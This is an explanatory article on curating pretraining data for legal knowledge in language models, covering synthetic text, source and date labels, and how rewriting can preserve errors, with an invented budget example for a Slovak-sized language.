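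A full-sized model may also not gain as much. For general factual knowledge, Yandex found that synthetic text which helped in short runs did not bring the expected gains in longer ones, probably because each useful fact made up a smaller share of a larger corpus. Extending the method to many more pages raised the score on a test of general facts by about 3 points in a short run. A longer run that combined all the improvements to the corpus gained about 5 points. Other changes can matter as much as legal text. In a separate comparison, changing only the model's architecture raised its score on the expert law test from 44.7% to 49.7%. The released model scored 49.6%, compared with 40.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a larger Chinese model.

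Synthetic text has its own risks. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used a language model to judge 10,000 documents from each of several sources and found more factual errors in synthetic text than in real text. Ambiguous synthetic questions can also cause errors. After Yandex trained a model on one about crows' eggs, the model gave the number of eggs when asked how long they take to hatch. Varying the wording and context of the synthetic questions removed the problem in the examples Yandex tested. The legal question "How long do I have to report a breach?" is also ambiguous, because the answer depends on whether the report goes to the regulator or to customers.

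### Attaching sources, dates and countries

Deleting every outdated page would also remove much that is still correct, such as most of the superseded EU guidance on breach notification. A label lets the developer keep the page and mark its limits. For Article 33 of the GDPR it could read:

> *Invented:* "Source: EUR-Lex. Type: regulation. Jurisdiction: European Union. Applies from: 25 May 2018. Checked: 1 December 2026."

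An article about a legal rule needs labels for both its publication date and the date of the law it describes, because a page from 2026 may describe a proposal and a page from 2017 may describe a rule that still applies.

Developers already train released models with some of these labels. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each training document for that model began with its content type, language, domain and source. The developers wanted to make training more efficient, which was also the aim of the experiments on source names. *Beyond URLs* found no noticeable benefit from coarse labels, so the tag "law" alone may be too vague. A tag with the country, subject and date seems more promising.

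That is an extrapolation, because those experiments did not test legal answers. To find out whether labels help a model choose the current rule over the one it replaced, the developer could train one copy of a model on labelled legal text, another on the same text without labels, and a third with the labels shuffled between pages. If correct labels help and shuffled ones don't, the model is using the information in the labels. Only some of the test questions should give a date and country, since users often leave them out.

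Much of the information for such labels can be extracted automatically. The pipeline of Gan and colleagues extracts publication dates, and Yandex's classifiers identify jurisdictions. But a wrong label could be worse than none. If a pipeline inferred the country from the language tag, it would label most of the "Bosnian" pages in HPLT 3.0 as Bosnian law, although the text is Serbian. Labels also don't help with a page that misstates the current rule.

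### Why rewriting can preserve an error

Rewriting uses a language model to turn a poor page into clear prose. Its designers want the rewritten page to mean the same as the original, which is a problem if the original is false:

> *Invented, before:* "GDPR breach?? firms get 96 hrs to tell the regulator, dont wait!!"
>
> *Invented, after:* "Under the GDPR, an organisation has 96 hours to notify the regulator of a data breach."

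The new sentence has the same wrong deadline and still lacks the exception. It is also more likely to pass a quality classifier, so rewriting may increase the chance that the error reaches a model.

Current rewriting systems are likely to preserve a page's legal errors because they are instructed to keep its meaning. *RePro* (2025) describes a rewriter that clarifies confusing passages and removes menus while keeping the essence of the text. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), the rewriter must not alter the meaning of the original, and a second model checks that all substantive content survives. The second model also checks factual correctness, but the rewriter cannot correct a false deadline without changing the page's meaning.

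A system can instead look for errors directly. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which concerns industrial procurement, describes making small edits to passages that seem factually wrong. A system that edits legal passages would need access to the official text. Without it, the system might change a correct figure of 72 hours to 96.

Rewriting can recover useful text from pages that filters would discard. Yu and colleagues trained a small model that removes menus and advertisements from a page and then decides whether to keep, edit, delete or rewrite it. When preparing its training examples, they had RePro rewrite pages marked for deletion if the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave them at least 1 out of 5. Building the cleaning model took more than 600 GPU-hours. When they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the cleaned text, leaving out the rewritten pages lowered the average score on 22 tests by 7.8%.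 The process doesn't check a page's claims against another source, so this result doesn't show that the rewritten claims are true.

Varshney and colleagues recovered low-scoring pages without rewriting them. They divided a web corpus into 200 levels of quality and, from below the top level, kept only timeless pages that required some reasoning and were not written for a general audience, about 10% of the text. Models trained on this selection did better at mathematics and coding than models trained on the unfiltered top level, but slightly worse on MMLU. A legal team would need different criteria, since Varshney's exclude plain-language advice and news of amendments. The team might look for low-scoring pages that cite a provision now in force.

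Rewriting also helps less when the original page is poor. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) continued the training of a model with 7 billion parameters on Portuguese web text. Adding rewritten versions of good pages raised the average score on 44 tasks by 3.4 points out of 100, while adding rewrites of poor pages raised it by only 0.5. On general knowledge, the model trained on good pages scored 48.2 without the rewrites and 44.8 with them. The researchers suggest that rewriting may have distorted some facts. They ran each version only once, and the pattern was much weaker in a smaller model, but the lower score on factual questions is still a concern for legal text.

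### A choice on a fixed budget

Suppose a team has $60,000 to improve a model's legal knowledge in a language about as common on the web as Slovak. Its corpus has 26 million pages, and a keyword search finds 260,000 that may concern law. At the price that Šuppa and colleagues measured, $3.42 per thousand short extracts, a language model could sort them for about $900. The rest of this example is invented:

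| Step | Cost | Measurement that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the legal pages, have lawyers code 400 of them and write 300 test questions | $24,900 | None, since the other steps depend on it |
| Remove spam networks | $500 | The pages selected contain errors far more often than other legal pages |
| Add current statutes and explanations | $10,000 | The model answers correctly with the statute in the prompt but not from memory, and few pages state the rule |
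| Train four versions of the model | $16,000 | The corpus changes affect enough test questions for a difference to show |

The lawyers find errors on 80 of the 400 pages, or 20%. The team's tests for spam networks select 30 pages, 24 of which contain errors. Removing all 30 lowers the error rate to 15% (56 out of 370) and loses six accurate pages. A stricter quality threshold would also lower the rate to 15% (30 out of 200), but it would lose 150 accurate pages, so the team chooses the tests.

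Next, the model answers the 300 questions from memory and gets 120 wrong. With the relevant statute in the prompt, it answers 90 of those correctly. For 70 of the 90, fewer than 100 pages in the corpus state the current rule, so adding text is justified. A statute states each rule only once, so the team also generates varied questions and explanations from it, and the lawyers check a sample. For the other 20, the corpus has plenty of pages on the rule, but most give an older version.

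The team then trains the four versions that would separate Yandex's two explanations. Removing the spam networks corrects 12 answers and spoils 9, while adding text corrects 30 and spoils 12. The paired formula used earlier for filters gives these changes in the score:

Removing: (12 − 9) / 300 = 1 ± 3.0 percentage points

Adding: (30 − 12) / 300 = 6 ± 4.2 percentage points

The added text probably helped. Removing spam made no measurable difference, but it is still worth doing because it costs little and loses few accurate pages. The margins of error don't account for chance differences between training runs, so the team spends $4,000 of the remaining $8,600 on training the version with added text again.

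A version with dates and countries attached would cost another $4,000. It is worth testing because the pages for 20 of the questions are mostly outdated. If this version answers clearly more of those 20 questions correctly than both unlabelled runs, the team should label the whole legal corpus. With so few questions, a difference of one or two could be chance, and the lawyers would have to write more questions before the team could decide.

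The budget does not cover rewriting pages. Rewriting would become worthwhile if the filters were discarding many accurate pages because of their prose. In that case, the team should rewrite only pages whose claims it has already checked against the law.
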